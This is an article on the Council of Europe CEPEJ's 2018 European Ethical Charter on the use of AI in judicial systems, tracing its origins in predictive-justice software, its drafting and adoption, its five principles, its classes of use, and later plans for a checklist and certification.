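# The CEPEJ's 2018 European Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems: drafting, adoption and reception

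## The CEPEJ and the software that claimed to predict court decisions

The *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) sets out five principles for anyone who builds, buys or regulates software that processes court decisions. They cover fundamental rights, non-discrimination, the quality and security of data, transparency, and the user's control over the tool. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted the Charter, which is not legally binding, in Strasbourg in December 2018. Most of the document is an appendix containing an expert study of AI in the courts (the Study). The Study is particularly concerned with software that, according to the companies selling it, could predict how judges would decide.

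### The CEPEJ and its powers

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental human rights organisation, larger than the European Union and separate from it. It had 47 member states in 2018 and has 46 now. According to a Council of Europe study of the CEPEJ, all of them have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg oversees how they apply it. Both individuals and states can bring cases there.

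The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, created the CEPEJ on 18 September 2002 by its *Resolution Res(2002)12 establishing the European Commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ)* (2002). The ministers reasoned that the rule of law depends on fair, efficient and accessible courts. The CEPEJ therefore compares how national court systems perform, looks for weak points and suggests remedies. In *European judicial systems* (2012), it described its job as proposing concrete solutions to help states apply the Council's existing standards, a kind of "after sale customer service" for legal norms.

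Each member state sends experts to the CEPEJ, where a secretariat assists them, and the European Union takes part in the work. Most of these experts belong to justice ministries or higher councils of justice. They know the public courts well but are much less familiar with the private market for legal software, and this became a handicap in 2018.

The CEPEJ is a consultative body that publishes evaluations of court systems and adopts guidelines, such as those of 2016 on "cyberjustice", the use of information technology in the courts. It cannot make rules that bind courts or companies. The Charter is therefore soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, and its effect depends on whether ministries, courts and vendors choose to follow it.

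### Predictive justice, open data and the market in 2018

Legal tech companies, mostly start-ups, use information technology to offer new legal services. Some sell case-law search engines, while others check contracts for contradictory clauses or run chatbots that inform litigants. The industry called one line of products "predictive justice". This software analysed large numbers of past decisions to estimate the outcome of a specialised type of dispute, such as a claim for redundancy pay. A user entered the features of the case, such as the length of employment, and received a chart showing the probability of each outcome and a likely range of compensation.

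The CEPEJ's August 2018 newsletter, *Justice of the future*, reported that supporters of predictive software promised more transparency, more foreseeable outcomes, more consistent case law, and judgments with less bias and error. Governments found this attractive, and vendors were pressing them to build the tools into public policy. The CEPEJ's main fear, also set out in the newsletter, was that if judges consulted the software every day, the average of past awards could become a standard they felt obliged to follow, although no legislature had passed it.

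The technology of the time gave some grounds for caution. The "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s applied rules that people had written by hand and, according to the CEPEJ's experts, became unworkable beyond 200 to 300 rules. The products of 2018 instead used machine learning to find statistical links in old decisions, such as those in divorce cases between the length of the marriage, the spouses' incomes and the sum awarded. Such links may be accidental, and the experts cited two mathematicians, Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo, who had warned that larger databases produce more accidental patterns. The experts also wanted the term "predictive justice" dropped as "ambiguous and misleading", because a prediction announces the future as a clairvoyant might, while a forecast starts from observed data.

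Software of this kind needs court decisions in bulk, which open data can provide. Open data on court decisions means a structured database that anyone can download and process by computer, under a licence that may forbid certain uses. This differs from publishing individual judgments for citizens to read, as the French government does on its legal website, Légifrance.

French law on publishing court decisions changed quickly, but practice moved more slowly. Until 2016 the authorities circulated only decisions they considered "of particular interest". Articles 20 and 21 of the Law for a Digital Republic, of 7 October 2016, made every decision publishable, apart from exceptions laid down by law, once someone had analysed the risk that readers could re-identify the people involved. In December 2017 the Justice Ministry told a senator that it was still waiting for the report of a commission under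 the law professor Loïc Cadiet before drafting the implementing rules (Sénat, *Expérimentation de la justice prédictive*, 2017).

Only five of the states and observers that the CEPEJ surveyed said they had no open data policy for court decisions in 2016. The experts doubted this figure because several respondents, including Belgium, Spain and Turkey, had confused public access to judgments with open data.

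Downloadable decisions allowed people to study judges as well as cases. Some French administrative decisions named the presiding judge, so people could calculate how often a given judge rejected appeals against orders to leave the country. France has since banned this use of data. Some commentators took the rejection rates as evidence of bias. The experts replied that a court next to a large detention centre hears different cases from a court that handles such disputes only occasionally, so the raw rates are not comparable.

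In April 2018 the CEPEJ tried to find out how large the market was with an online survey. Few people replied, some private operators showed little interest, and the CEPEJ's own members could name only the tools that public bodies were using. The experts so relied on published literature and listed eight products, warning that the list was incomplete. Four were French: the search engine Doctrine.fr, the analysis tools Prédictice and Case Law Analytics, and JurisData Analytics, which combined search and analysis. The other four were British or American, including HART, which police in Durham were testing to estimate a suspect's risk of reoffending.

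The customers were mainly insurers, lawyers and company legal departments. Allianz already offered its policyholders predictive software to assess whether a claim was worth pursuing. Judges in the member states, however, did not seem to use such programs in their daily work. According to a ministerial answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, developing an AI algorithm was the core activity of about 3% of the roughly 200 legal-tech companies on record in France in 2018.

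### The University College London experiment

The best-known evidence that software could predict court decisions came from a team based largely at University College London, one of whose members later co-wrote the Study. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, October 2016) reported an experiment on 584 of the court's decisions. The team's program used only text to predict whether the court had found a violation of the Convention. It learned to give positive weight to words that tended to appear where the court had found a violation and negative weight to words that tended to appear where it had not. Its answer matched the court's in 79% of cases. It was more accurate when using the part of the judgment that describes the facts than the part that applies the Convention to them.

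Others soon cited the figure, not always accurately. In 2017 the French legal scholar Boris Barraud took it as support for the view that judges reason by syllogism, and asked whether computers might one day deliver judgments. By December 2019 the French government had mistakenly attributed the Strasbourg experiment to HART, the Durham police tool, in a written answer to a parliamentary question. The answer, which appears in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), presented the result as a failure, saying that an error rate above 20% was too high for a decision aid.

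The CEPEJ's experts had a different objection, which concerned the program's input. The facts in a Strasbourg judgment are the court's own account, and choosing which facts matter and how to describe them is already part of deciding the case. So the program was matching groups of words in the judges' text to a decision the judges had already made. A new applicant's account has not been through that selection. Most applicants also never reach a judgment. In 2017 the court rejected as inadmissible, or struck from its list, about 70,000 applications, under criteria that leave it wide discretion. The experts concluded that the program could not predict an outcome from a future applicant's own account.

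They were imprecise in writing that the program's material came largely from the judges' reasoning, since its best results had come from the statement of facts. Their argument holds only because the court also writes that statement. If it does hold, the experiment's most striking result, the program's accuracy on the facts, could mean either that the facts determine the outcome or that the court describes the facts with the outcome in mind.

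Later researchers in the same field have largely conceded the point, though some went on working as before. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions made by the European Court* (2019) again used final judgments as input, while suggesting that such a model could help the court decide which applications to take first, a stage at which no final judgment exists. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) describes how the outcome can affect the way the facts are written. Where a state has a duty to protect someone, the court may dwell on the failures of the authorities and find a violation, or dwell on their efforts and find none. It may also stress particular facts to show that a case resembles a precedent or departs from it. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights* (2024) lists among its limitations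 that statements of facts are typically not final until the outcome is known. These admissions carry weight because they come from people who build the models, but they include no estimate of how far accuracy would fall on an applicant's own filing.

The programs now belong to an earlier generation. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026), language models forecast the outcomes of Strasbourg free-speech cases by arguing step by step in up to 1,000 words. They refer to numbered paragraphs of the facts and to precedents from a list.

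### The trial at Rennes and Douai

The second piece of evidence came from the appeal courts of Rennes, in Brittany, and Douai, in northern France, where judges tried out Prédictice's software for about three months in spring 2017.

Accounts differ on who wanted the trial, but they are compatible, and the commercial push seems to have come first. The CEPEJ's experts wrote that the Justice Ministry took the initiative and the two courts agreed. In its answer to the Sénat, the ministry started earlier, with a public prize that the company had won in November 2016 for a tool that calculates the compensation a court awards, and with judges who were keen to take part. Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, describe some of what happened between the prize and the trial. They studied the trial in one of the two courts and gave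 the company a pseudonym. The prize came out of a hackathon, a short programming contest, and the company could use the money to develop an application for a trial with the ministry's support. Not everyone in the company favoured the trial; one person there, who had also trained as a lawyer, pushed it through. At the court, the first president backed the project and a call went out for volunteers.

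The software the judges received did less than the label "predictive justice" suggests. It analysed civil, employment and commercial decisions from all the French appeal courts. It was meant to quantify the sums that the two courts awarded and show where awards differed by region in similar cases. The declared aim was to reduce excessive variation between judgments, in the name of equality before the law. The judges had already had free access to the same decisions for years through an internal database, JURICA, which the ministry opened to the company for this project.

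The ministry and the first president's office at Rennes announced the result on 9 October 2017, in a statement that Artificial Lawyer's *French Magistrates See 'No Additional Value' in Predictive Legal AI* (2017) reproduces. They acknowledged the approach was modern but said the software needed considerable improvement. As it stood, they said, it offered no added value to judges who already had very good tools for analysing the case law of the appeal courts and of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases.

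A year later the CEPEJ's experts, one of whom presided over the Rennes court, were much harsher. They attributed the program's "aberrant or inappropriate results" to its failure to distinguish words that merely occurred in a judge's reasoning from the considerations that had decided the case. This is the most serious charge against the software and the hardest to assess, because the experts gave neither an example nor an error rate.

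Licoppe and Dumoulin give an account from outside the ministry and the company, but they interviewed only the company's project leader and four judges, about half of the participants at that court. All the judges had tried the program occasionally before losing interest. They said it returned too many irrelevant results and did not let them search properly by their own criteria. The court's computers were also so old that many judges saw only a degraded version of the interface, and some visitors from other courts could not connect to the wifi.

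The judges also had tools of their own. One chamber used an Excel sheet that set compensation for unfair dismissal by the employee's age and length of service, and a national reference guide covered bodily injury. One judge remarked that the courts had not waited for a start-up before trying to harmonise their decisions. The volunteers did take an interest in looking up their own past decisions to see whether they were above or below the average. The interviews support the official conclusion that the tool added little. They are weaker evidence for the criticism that it treated words as causes, since irrelevant search results can have other explanations.

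Artificial Lawyer, a trade news site, argued that the judges had missed the point, because such software doesn't have to out-think an experienced lawyer with unlimited time, only work much faster. This objection is weaker because the judges already had a searchable database and their own compensation tables. A tool that hides the useful decisions among irrelevant ones also saves little time.

According to the October 2017 statement, a new round of tests with other appeal courts might follow once the company had developed its product further. The ministry later launched its own algorithm, DataJust, in early 2020 and then abandoned it, as the deputy Patrick Hetzel noted in *Justice prédictive DataJust*, where he asked the minister what the experiment had cost.

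## How the Charter was drafted and adopted

### From a planned report to a charter

The CEPEJ took up AI later than the French courts did. Its national members met in plenary on 29 and 30 June 2017, soon after the spring trial at Rennes and Douai, but the *Abridged report* (2017) of that meeting records no decision on AI. The CEPEJ's working group on the quality of justice, CEPEJ-GT-QUAL (the Working Group), later took on the drafting. The agenda published by the Council of Europe for the Working Group's 22nd meeting, also in 2017, covered access to justice in the digital age and the follow-up to the 2016 cyberjustice guidelines, but not AI.

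A formal mandate followed on 15 December 2017 in the CEPEJ's *2018–2019 Activity Programme* (2017), which provided for "a report (or other tools)" on AI and predictive justice. The report was to cover the limits on their use, particularly under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The programme allowed for scientific experts and a conference, but did not mention a charter. Access dates in the Study's footnotes show that work was already under way that month.

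The CEPEJ cancelled the plenary planned for 7 and 8 December 2017 because of budget constraints, according to its *Meeting report* (2018) on its evaluation group. The full membership therefore could not discuss the new task until the next plenary, in June 2018.

In April 2018 the CEPEJ sent an online survey to representatives of the member states and of civil society, but received few replies. Latvia reported that it was exploring machine learning to process court statistics and estimate the staff and money its courts would need. The experts filled the gaps with published work, such as a French blog post by Emmanuel Barthe on the reality behind the hype about AI in law. As a result, they knew much more about how the software worked than about who was using it.

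On 27 June 2018 the CEPEJ opened its plenary with a morning of talks. In the programme, CEPEJ's *Artificial intelligence and judicial systems* (2018), the organisers complained that people kept repeating technical terms that few understood, and asked how anyone could make meaningful policy on that basis. Giuseppe Contissa, a professor of legal informatics in Rome, spoke about efficiency, and the French philosopher Jean Lassègue explained what AI is. Aleš Završnik, a criminologist from Ljubljana, covered criminal justice. Dory Reiling, an honorary senior judge from the Netherlands, discussed what part AI could play in a judge's decision. Francesco Contini, a Bologna-based researcher on court systems, then led an exchange of views with the members titled "Towards a European ethic for algorithms?"

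None of the speakers came from a company. A visitor representing NAPPS, an American association of process servers, recalled in *CEPEJ Study Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the experts did discuss the firms and products on the market, many of them American.

The members had no text to vote on at the June plenary. The CEPEJ's *Draft agenda* (2018) lists no draft charter among the documents, only a report of the Working Group's 23rd meeting. The experts were still working on the Study on 16 July, when they consulted the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement on responsible AI. By August, the CEPEJ had said in its newsletter that it wanted a role in the debate on AI in the courts.

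Sometime before late September, the planned report became a charter with a study attached. It is not clear who decided this. The secretariat's account of the September meeting records what the Working Group had ordered at its previous meeting on several other subjects, but not on this one. The change mattered because a report on the limits of predictive software would mainly have informed ministries, while a charter also gives courts and companies principles to adopt.

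### The Riga meeting

The Working Group met at the Latvian Ministry of Justice in Riga on 25 and 26 September 2018. Xavier Ronsin, president of the Rennes appeal court, presented a complete draft consisting of six principles, a checklist, the Study, a list of possible uses of AI and a glossary. According to the CEPEJ's *Meeting report* (2018), the members praised the draft's quality and discussed its scope and intended readers at length. They hoped it would become an important reference for national authorities even though it would not be binding. They approved it after making several changes.

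The members amended the principles and cut them from six to five. The secretariat did not record whether they dropped one or merged two, or which principles were affected. A merger is plausible because two of the final five combine ideas that could stand alone. One covers quality and security, and the other covers transparency, impartiality and fairness.

The members also moved the checklist to the end, as the last appendix. Again the secretariat gave no reason. In the adopted text, a footnote to the list of products refers to a bibliography in Appendix IV, which looks like a leftover from an earlier arrangement. Appendix IV is the checklist, and the table of contents lists no bibliography.

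In the third change, the members added "and their environment" to the draft title, which had referred only to "judicial systems". Their recorded aim was to cover private actors, such as insurance companies, that might use software originally designed to support the work of judges. They gave the example of tools "improperly named" predictive justice. The change was sensible because the main customers for such tools were outside the courts, so a charter for the courts alone would not have covered most of their use.

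Before the plenary, the Working Group decided to consult the CEPEJ's group on mediation and the Consultative Council of European Judges, a Council of Europe advisory body made up of judges. The report of the judges' November plenary mentions no discussion of the draft, though the judges may have replied in writing. There was little time for consultation, since the vote in Strasbourg came only about ten weeks after the Riga meeting.

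A public conference followed in Riga on 27 September, which the CEPEJ broadcast live on its website. According to the programme, CEPEJ's *L'intelligence artificielle au service du pouvoir judiciaire* (2018), academics, legal professionals and representatives of judicial institutions from several countries were to discuss how AI could support the courts and which values should guide its use. The Working Group had approved the text of the Charter the day before, so any influence the conference had on it must have come through later edits or the remaining consultations.

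### The experts and the missing companies

Ronsin and Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, wrote the Study. Agnès Maîtrepierre, a French judge who sat on the consultative committee of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, contributed to it. Contini, Lassègue, Reiling and Završnik, who had all spoken in June, helped to refine the text, as did Francesco De Santis, a professor of human rights procedure in Naples. Contissa is not on the list of experts, but the inventory of products draws on work he had written with Giovanni Sartori.

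The two authors had first-hand knowledge of the best-known evidence on predictive software. Lampos had co-written the paper on the London experiment with Strasbourg judgments. The Study's criticism of what that experiment could show is more credible with his name on it, since he had no obvious motive to play down his own result.

Ronsin's position was more awkward because his own court had tried Prédictice's software and his office had co-signed the public statement against it. He was well placed to know about the judges' experience with the software, but he was also a party to the disagreement. The Study criticised the product harshly without giving an example, and the list of experts includes nobody from the company who could have responded.

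Lampos, the only computer scientist among the eight, does not appear on the Riga attendance list. Of the experts who worked on the Study, only Ronsin, the judge among them, is listed. Six members attended: four judges, an official of the Portuguese justice ministry and a director from the Danish court administration. They revised principles on machine learning at the meeting. The European Commission and organisations of lawyers, bailiffs and court-appointed experts sent observers. No legal-tech company or insurer attended, although the members changed the title with insurers in mind.

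The CEPEJ's *Terms of reference of the Working Group on quality of justice* expl
 part of this. Under these rules, the group had six members, whom the CEPEJ's Bureau appointed for their knowledge of how courts operate, and AI was one of its eleven tasks. Non-governmental organisations with observer status could attend by invitation, but the rules made no similar provision for companies. The group could seek advice from outside experts, however, so it could have asked a vendor to comment on the draft.

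Companies that had shown little interest in the April survey are partly responsible for the omission, but it is still hard to reconcile with the CEPEJ's own aims. In a presentation note, the secretariat of the CEPEJ (2018) put private companies first among those the Charter was meant for. The experts wrote that any public debate on these tools had to include legal-tech companies. Yet the drafters had to weigh trade secrets against transparency, and the meeting report does not record any company telling them what it could realistically disclose.

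### Adoption in Strasbourg

The CEPEJ adopted the Charter at its 31st plenary, held in Strasbourg on 3 and 4 December 2018. João Arsénio de Oliveira, the Portuguese official who chaired the Working Group, presented the draft. The vote was unanimous, according to *Adoption of a European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence* (2018) by the UIHJ, the international union of bailiffs. The UIHJ was not a neutral source, since it had taken part in the drafting meetings as an observer and intended to promote the text, but there is no particular reason to doubt its account of the vote. Only those present were counted, and at least seven national members had sent their apologies, including those of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden.

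The members also decided to send the Charter to the Committee of Ministers, asking it to "take note" of the text and encourage member states to circulate and apply it, according to the CEPEJ's *Abridged report* (2018) of the plenary. At the same meeting, they adopted a guide on how courts should communicate with the media and several documents on mediation, but they asked the Committee only to take note of those. They evidently wanted more political support for the Charter.

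It is unclear whether the Committee of Ministers gave the Charter its encouragement. When the Working Group next met, in March 2019, Oliveira reported that the Charter had had an excellent reception. He mentioned two presentations to EU institutions, one at the European Commission in December 2018 and the other on 1 March 2019 at the Council of the European Union, where the EU's governments meet. The CEPEJ's *Meeting report* (2019) contains nothing about a response from the Committee of Ministers. It does cite the Committee's declaration of 13 February 2019 on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, but that is a separate text and not evidence that the Committee endorsed the Charter. The Committee's encouragement would have added political weight without making the Charter binding.

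The CEPEJ adopted the Charter, although the Council of Europe (2018) announced in the headline of its 4 December press release that the Council itself had done so. The CEPEJ's members cannot commit their governments to a text of this kind.

It is also unclear exactly what the CEPEJ adopted. The plenary's decision refers to the whole document, including the appendices. In the introduction, though, the CEPEJ "formally adopts" only the five principles and gives them the Charter's title. The printed edition of February 2019 also carries a notice that the opinions in it are the authors' responsibility and do not necessarily reflect the Council of Europe's official policy. The safest reading is that the CEPEJ fully backs the principles, while particular judgments in the Study, such as the one on Prédictice, are the experts' own.

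### Was it the first European text?

While work on the Charter was still in progress, the Council of Europe announced on its website that the Charter would be the first on the subject from a European organisation. After adoption, official descriptions made this claim in at least three ways, some stronger than others.

The plenary makes the broadest claim, presenting the Charter as providing, "for the first time in Europe", a framework of principles to guide policymakers, legislators and justice professionals as AI develops in national judicial processes. The Council of Europe's page *CEPEJ European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* calls it the first European text setting out ethical principles on AI in judicial systems. The secretariat's presentation note makes the most limited claim, describing the Charter as the first European instrument to set out five principles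 for the automated processing of judicial decisions and data using AI.

By 2018, other texts already covered much of the Charter's subject. Convention 108 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which were binding, unlike the Charter, protected personal data, including data in court decisions. The committee that oversees Convention 108 had issued guidelines on big data in 2017. A Council of Europe study on algorithms and human rights had suggested that companies disclose key facts about their systems, such as the variables and training data, if they would not publish the code. The CEPEJ cites all of these in the Charter, along with general reports on AI from France and the House of Lords.

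The Charter's closest predecessor was the CEPEJ's 2016 guidelines on cyberjustice. The experts described the Study as a continuation of that thinking. Yannick Meneceur, who became the Council of Europe's adviser on AI, also described the work on open data and AI in September 2018 as following on from the guidelines. The plenary's wording is overstated if it suggests that nobody in Europe had offered courts principles on new technology before.

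The European Union was working on the subject at the same time. Agence Europe's *First version of 2019-2023 online justice action plan focuses on artificial intelligence* reported that a draft of the EU's plan for online justice, dated 17 September 2018, gave AI a prominent place. The Austrian Presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a discussion paper that raised bias, the profiling of judges and the risk that statistical results would start to work as norms, all of which were among the CEPEJ's main worries. The overlap is not surprising, because the CEPEJ's president, Georg Stawa, was an official at the Austrian justice ministry and reported to the December plenary on behalf of the presidency. Neither EU text was an adopted set of principles.

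Lupo (2022) compiled and analysed a set of ethical documents on AI and singled out the Charter as unique, which gives the narrower claim some outside support. If that collection contained no counterpart more than three years after the Charter's adoption, an earlier one is unlikely, although Lupo could have missed it. The claim therefore appears to hold in the sense closest to the secretariat's wording, that the Charter was the first set of principles a European intergovernmental body adopted specifically for the use of AI on court decisions and judicial data.

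## What the Charter asks and how to check a tool against it

The CEPEJ wants everyone the Charter addresses, including the companies that design the software and the legislators who regulate it, to review regularly how well they apply its principles. Anyone who does not fully apply a principle should explain why, where appropriate, and draw up a plan to do so. Independent authorities could also check periodically how widely people follow the Charter, but the CEPEJ did not say which authorities or how often.

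### The five principles

The first principle is respect for fundamental rights. A tool must have a clear purpose and comply with the European Convention on Human Rights and Convention 108. If it helps settle disputes, assists judges or guides the public, it must not weaken access to a judge, the independence of judges or the right to a fair trial. A fair trial requires equality of arms, meaning that neither side is at a serious procedural disadvantage, and each side must be able to contest the other's case. The Study therefore concludes that if a court relies on a compensation scale, the parties should know how many decisions went into it, where those decisions came from and how representative they are, so that they can dispute the scale before the judge.

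The CEPEJ prefers that designers build rules against rights violations into a tool from the start, an approach it calls "human-rights-by-design", but it doesn't specify the rules. In a footnote, it adds that the designers make the ethical choice, which is "not left to the user". This is in some tension with the fifth principle, under which AI should increase the user's autonomy.

The next principle is non-discrimination. Software that sorts people into groups can expose existing discrimination, but it can also repeat or worsen it. Developers and users must prevent this, taking particular care with data that directly or indirectly reveal characteristics such as ethnic origin, health, political opinions or socio-economic background. When they find discrimination, they must consider measures to limit it or, if possible, neutralise it.

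The CEPEJ set no test for when a result is discriminatory, though the experts knew the question was hard. They discussed COMPAS, American software that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company replied that the two groups were equally represented among the "true positives", the people who had actually reoffended. A designer may be unable to satisfy both measures of fairness at once, and the second principle doesn't say which to choose.

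Under the principle of quality and security, designers should draw on the knowledge of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and social scientists, preferably in mixed teams. They must take court decisions from certified sources, leave them unmodified until the software has been trained on them, and keep the models in a secure environment. The CEPEJ's English text refers to "intangible data", apparently using "intangible" in its French sense of "unalterable". The experts also warned against leaving out decisions poorly suited to the software, such as those with little reasoning. The rule against modification would not prevent this, because a vendor could leave out decisions without altering any.

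The fourth principle covers transparency, impartiality and fairness, and it leaves the most room for choice. When a tool may significantly affect people's lives, the CEPEJ asks for a balance between the company's intellectual property and the public's need to know how the tool works. One option is full disclosure, with open source code and documentation. If trade secrets prevent this, the company could instead explain in plain language what the tool does, how well it performs and how often it may be wrong. The Charter also says that independent experts "could" audit or certify the tool.

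Other parts of the document set a higher standard. In the introduction, the CEPEJ calls certification by an external and independent expert "essential", and in the Study the experts want "total transparency" from any algorithm that may contribute to court decisions. A critic can therefore quote the introduction or the Study against a company that relies on the wording of the principle to keep its algorithm secret.

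The CEPEJ calls its fifth principle "under user control". Judges and lawyers must be able at any moment to look up the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from that result because of the particular features of a case. Litigants must be told in clear language whether the tool's answer is binding, what other options they have, and that they have a right to legal advice and to go to court. They must also be told about any AI processing of their case before or during the proceedings, and they may object to it so that a court within the meaning of Article 6 hears the case directly.

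This right to object is easy to apply to an online platform that proposes a settlement, because the litigant can refuse and go to court. It is much less clear how it applies when a judge consults the software, since the case is already before a court. The CEPEJ does not say whether the judge must then disregard the estimate, or how anyone could check that the judge had done so. The experts were more specific about criminal trials, writing that whenever a judge suggests using an algorithm, the person concerned should be able to challenge its scientific validity, the weight it gives to each factor and any wrong conclusions.

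### Four classes of use

In Appendix II the CEPEJ sorted the uses of AI into four classes.

| Class | Uses | Main reasons and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| To be encouraged | Case-law search; chatbots and document templates that give people access to the law; forecasts of the staff and money courts will need | These tools help people find information; judges should help to interpret statistics about their courts |
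| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Compensation scales in some civil disputes; support for out-of-court settlement; online dispute resolution; locating crime | Scales need a well-chosen sample of decisions; litigants must be able to reach a real court; police find more crime where software sends them |
| To be considered after further scientific study | Judge profiling; anticipating court decisions | Statistics on words and outcomes do not reveal why a judge decided as he or she did |
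| To be considered with the most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal cases; a "quantity-based norm" that ties judges to the mass of past decisions | A group's record can count against each of its members; a large number of decisions cannot replace the law |

Case-law search is in the top class because it adds to existing keyword searches and can link legislation, judgments and legal theory. Risk scores for defendants are in the bottom class. The CEPEJ objected that they were discriminatory and deterministic, and left too little room for rehabilitation, but it would accept software that only gathers information faster for probation officers. It wanted the quantity-based norm "rejected", so it is odd to list it under the heading "to be considered".

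Compensation scales are hard to separate from outcome prediction, since both can come from the same software and the same decisions. The experts raised this problem themselves and answered that a scale is information about how things stand, not an instruction to judges. But a vendor can describe its product either way, so a change of marketing could move a tool up a class. The CEPEJ also put insurers' use of predictive software to steer customers away from court in the second class, although it wrote in the same entry that such systems could not be considered impartial and reliable. It thought the best solution was for a trained mediator or a lawyer to take part.

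The CEPEJ objected to judge profiling because the figures reflect local conditions more than a judge's biases, the same objection the experts had to the rejection rates of French administrative judges. It also saw no point in profiling the members of a panel that publishes no dissenting opinions, because a judge may have voted against the panel's decision. It was more favourable to giving judges statistics on their own work, which had interested the volunteers in the 2017 French trial, as long as nobody else could use them.

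The five principles contain no rule on whether databases should include judges' names. The experts discussed this in the Study and accepted that each judgment must name the judges, so that people can check that they were lawfully appointed and impartial. They were more worried about downloadable databases, because companies could combine the names with data from social networks to look for political or religious leanings, and lawyers could use the results to pick a favourable court.

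The experts gave two answers on publishing professionals' names, and a lawmaker could cite the Study for either. In their chapter on open data, they suggested weighing the value of publishing names by type of dispute and level of court. They noted that in Switzerland, where judges hold elected office, publication makes them accountable, and that the European Court of Human Rights lets people search by a judge's name but not calculate statistics on that judge. Near the end of the Study, however, they called it "a simple precaution" to prohibit the public release of professionals' names in raw databases.

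### How an average could come to bind judges

The CEPEJ feared that an average could become a standard. The experts argued in several parts of the Study that once software has calculated what courts usually award, a judge who awards something else may have to explain the difference. French judges must settle disputes according to the rules of law, and the experts asked whether making them also justify each departure from a statistical trend would be "tantamount to removing them from office". Where the courts are not fully independent, the government might monitor judges who depart from the figure.

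Judges would also have a personal reason to follow the software, because a judge who goes against it takes on more responsibility if the decision turns out badly. The experts expected this to matter most where judges depend on a popular vote or could face disciplinary action.

If most judges keep to the average, their decisions become data for the next version of the software. The experts called this a "performative" effect, in which a scale ends up representing only itself. An average also leaves out the hierarchy of the courts, although in many countries the supreme courts ensure that everyone interprets the law the same way. Following the average may discourage judges from responding to new legislation or changed social conditions.

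The mechanism is plausible, but the experts gave no example of a judge who had followed an average against their own view. The experts also wanted some of the uniformity they feared. They described scales as "a powerful tool for harmonising case-law" and expected AI to make them more accurate and give them more weight. As a safeguard, they said scales should inform judges without binding them. The distinction is legally sound, but the pressure they described would exist even if a scale had no legal force.

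### The 2018 checklist

Developers and others can use the checklist in Appendix IV to assess their own tools. For each principle, they tick a box on a scale that runs from full integration on the left to none on the right. They then count the ticks in each column. The column with the most ticks shows whether the tool is compatible with the Charter, needs further measures or is not compatible.

In an invented example, a company offers an employment court a tool that estimates compensation for unfair dismissal. The company has trained it on certified appeal judgments, runs it on secure servers and has published the code. Judges can look up the decisions behind each estimate and are free to ignore it, and the parties can object to the tool's use. But the tool also uses the employee's postcode. If two employees have the same salary and length of service, it produces a lower estimate for the one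 from the poorer district.

An honest assessor would tick the left-hand box for fundamental rights, quality and security, transparency, and user control, and the right-hand box for non-discrimination. The tool would therefore be compatible with the Charter by four ticks to one. A stricter assessor might also tick the right-hand box for fundamental rights, because Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights, but the tool would still pass by three ticks to two.

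This is a serious flaw in the method, because secure servers do not help an employee who receives a low estimate. The CEPEJ warned that the evaluation was "purely informative and by no means equates to any certification", but a company could still truthfully tell customers that its product had been assessed as compatible.

### The plan for certification

Two years later the CEPEJ looked into having someone other than the developer check tools. Quiniou (2020), in *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, turned the five principles into points an inspector could verify. To test for discrimination, for example, the inspector would change one detail at a time, such as a litigant's surname, home address or income, and see whether the result changed. This would expose the invented tool's use of postcodes.

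Quiniou, a Paris barrister and university lecturer, also proposed answers to questions the Charter left open. Companies could hand over their entire source code in confidence, while public authorities would make their own tools open source. Vendors of predictive software would remove the judge's name and the court's location from their data. Before entering the service, litigants would have to click on a notice about the use of AI, where they could opt out and go to an ordinary court.

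There were five options for who should assess a tool: the developer, the CEPEJ or a linked institute, approved outside bodies, a software plug-in that monitored the tool continuously, or a mixture of these. Quiniou did not think self-assessment was enough in such a sensitive field and saw advantages in a mixture. The developer would start with an impact assessment, which could include the 2018 checklist. Approved bodies could then examine technical matters such as security, leaving the CEPEJ to concentrate on human rights and discrimination.

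Quiniou considered mandatory certification more appropriate for the courts than a voluntary scheme. If certification were voluntary and required full disclosure of the code, the companies with the most advanced algorithms might choose not to seek it.

The plenary adopted the study in December 2020. In February 2021 the Working Group concluded that publicising the Charter and writing technical guidelines would help but would not be enough to get it applied. According to the CEPEJ's meeting report, the group chose to begin with a simple label, which assessors would award based on the tool's interface and the owner's own statements and reports. A more demanding certificate might follow after a trial period.

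By December 2021 the CEPEJ had dropped the full labelling scheme. In a revised roadmap, the CEPEJ (2021) questioned whether a separate label would add anything, since the European Union's draft law on AI would make certification compulsory for high-risk systems, including those used in justice. It planned instead to produce a practical assessment tool, test it in a pilot project, set up an advisory board and a public register of AI systems, and offer training. A program that had gone through a thorough, published assessment could still receive a label, but the CEPEJ was now relying mainly on the kind of guidance that its Working Group had found insufficient ten months earlier.

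Deferring to the EU avoided duplication but left a gap, because EU law directly affects only somewhat more than half of the Council of Europe's member states. Even in those states, according to the Council of Europe, the duty to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights will not apply until December 2027, postponed from mid-2026.

### The Assessment Tool

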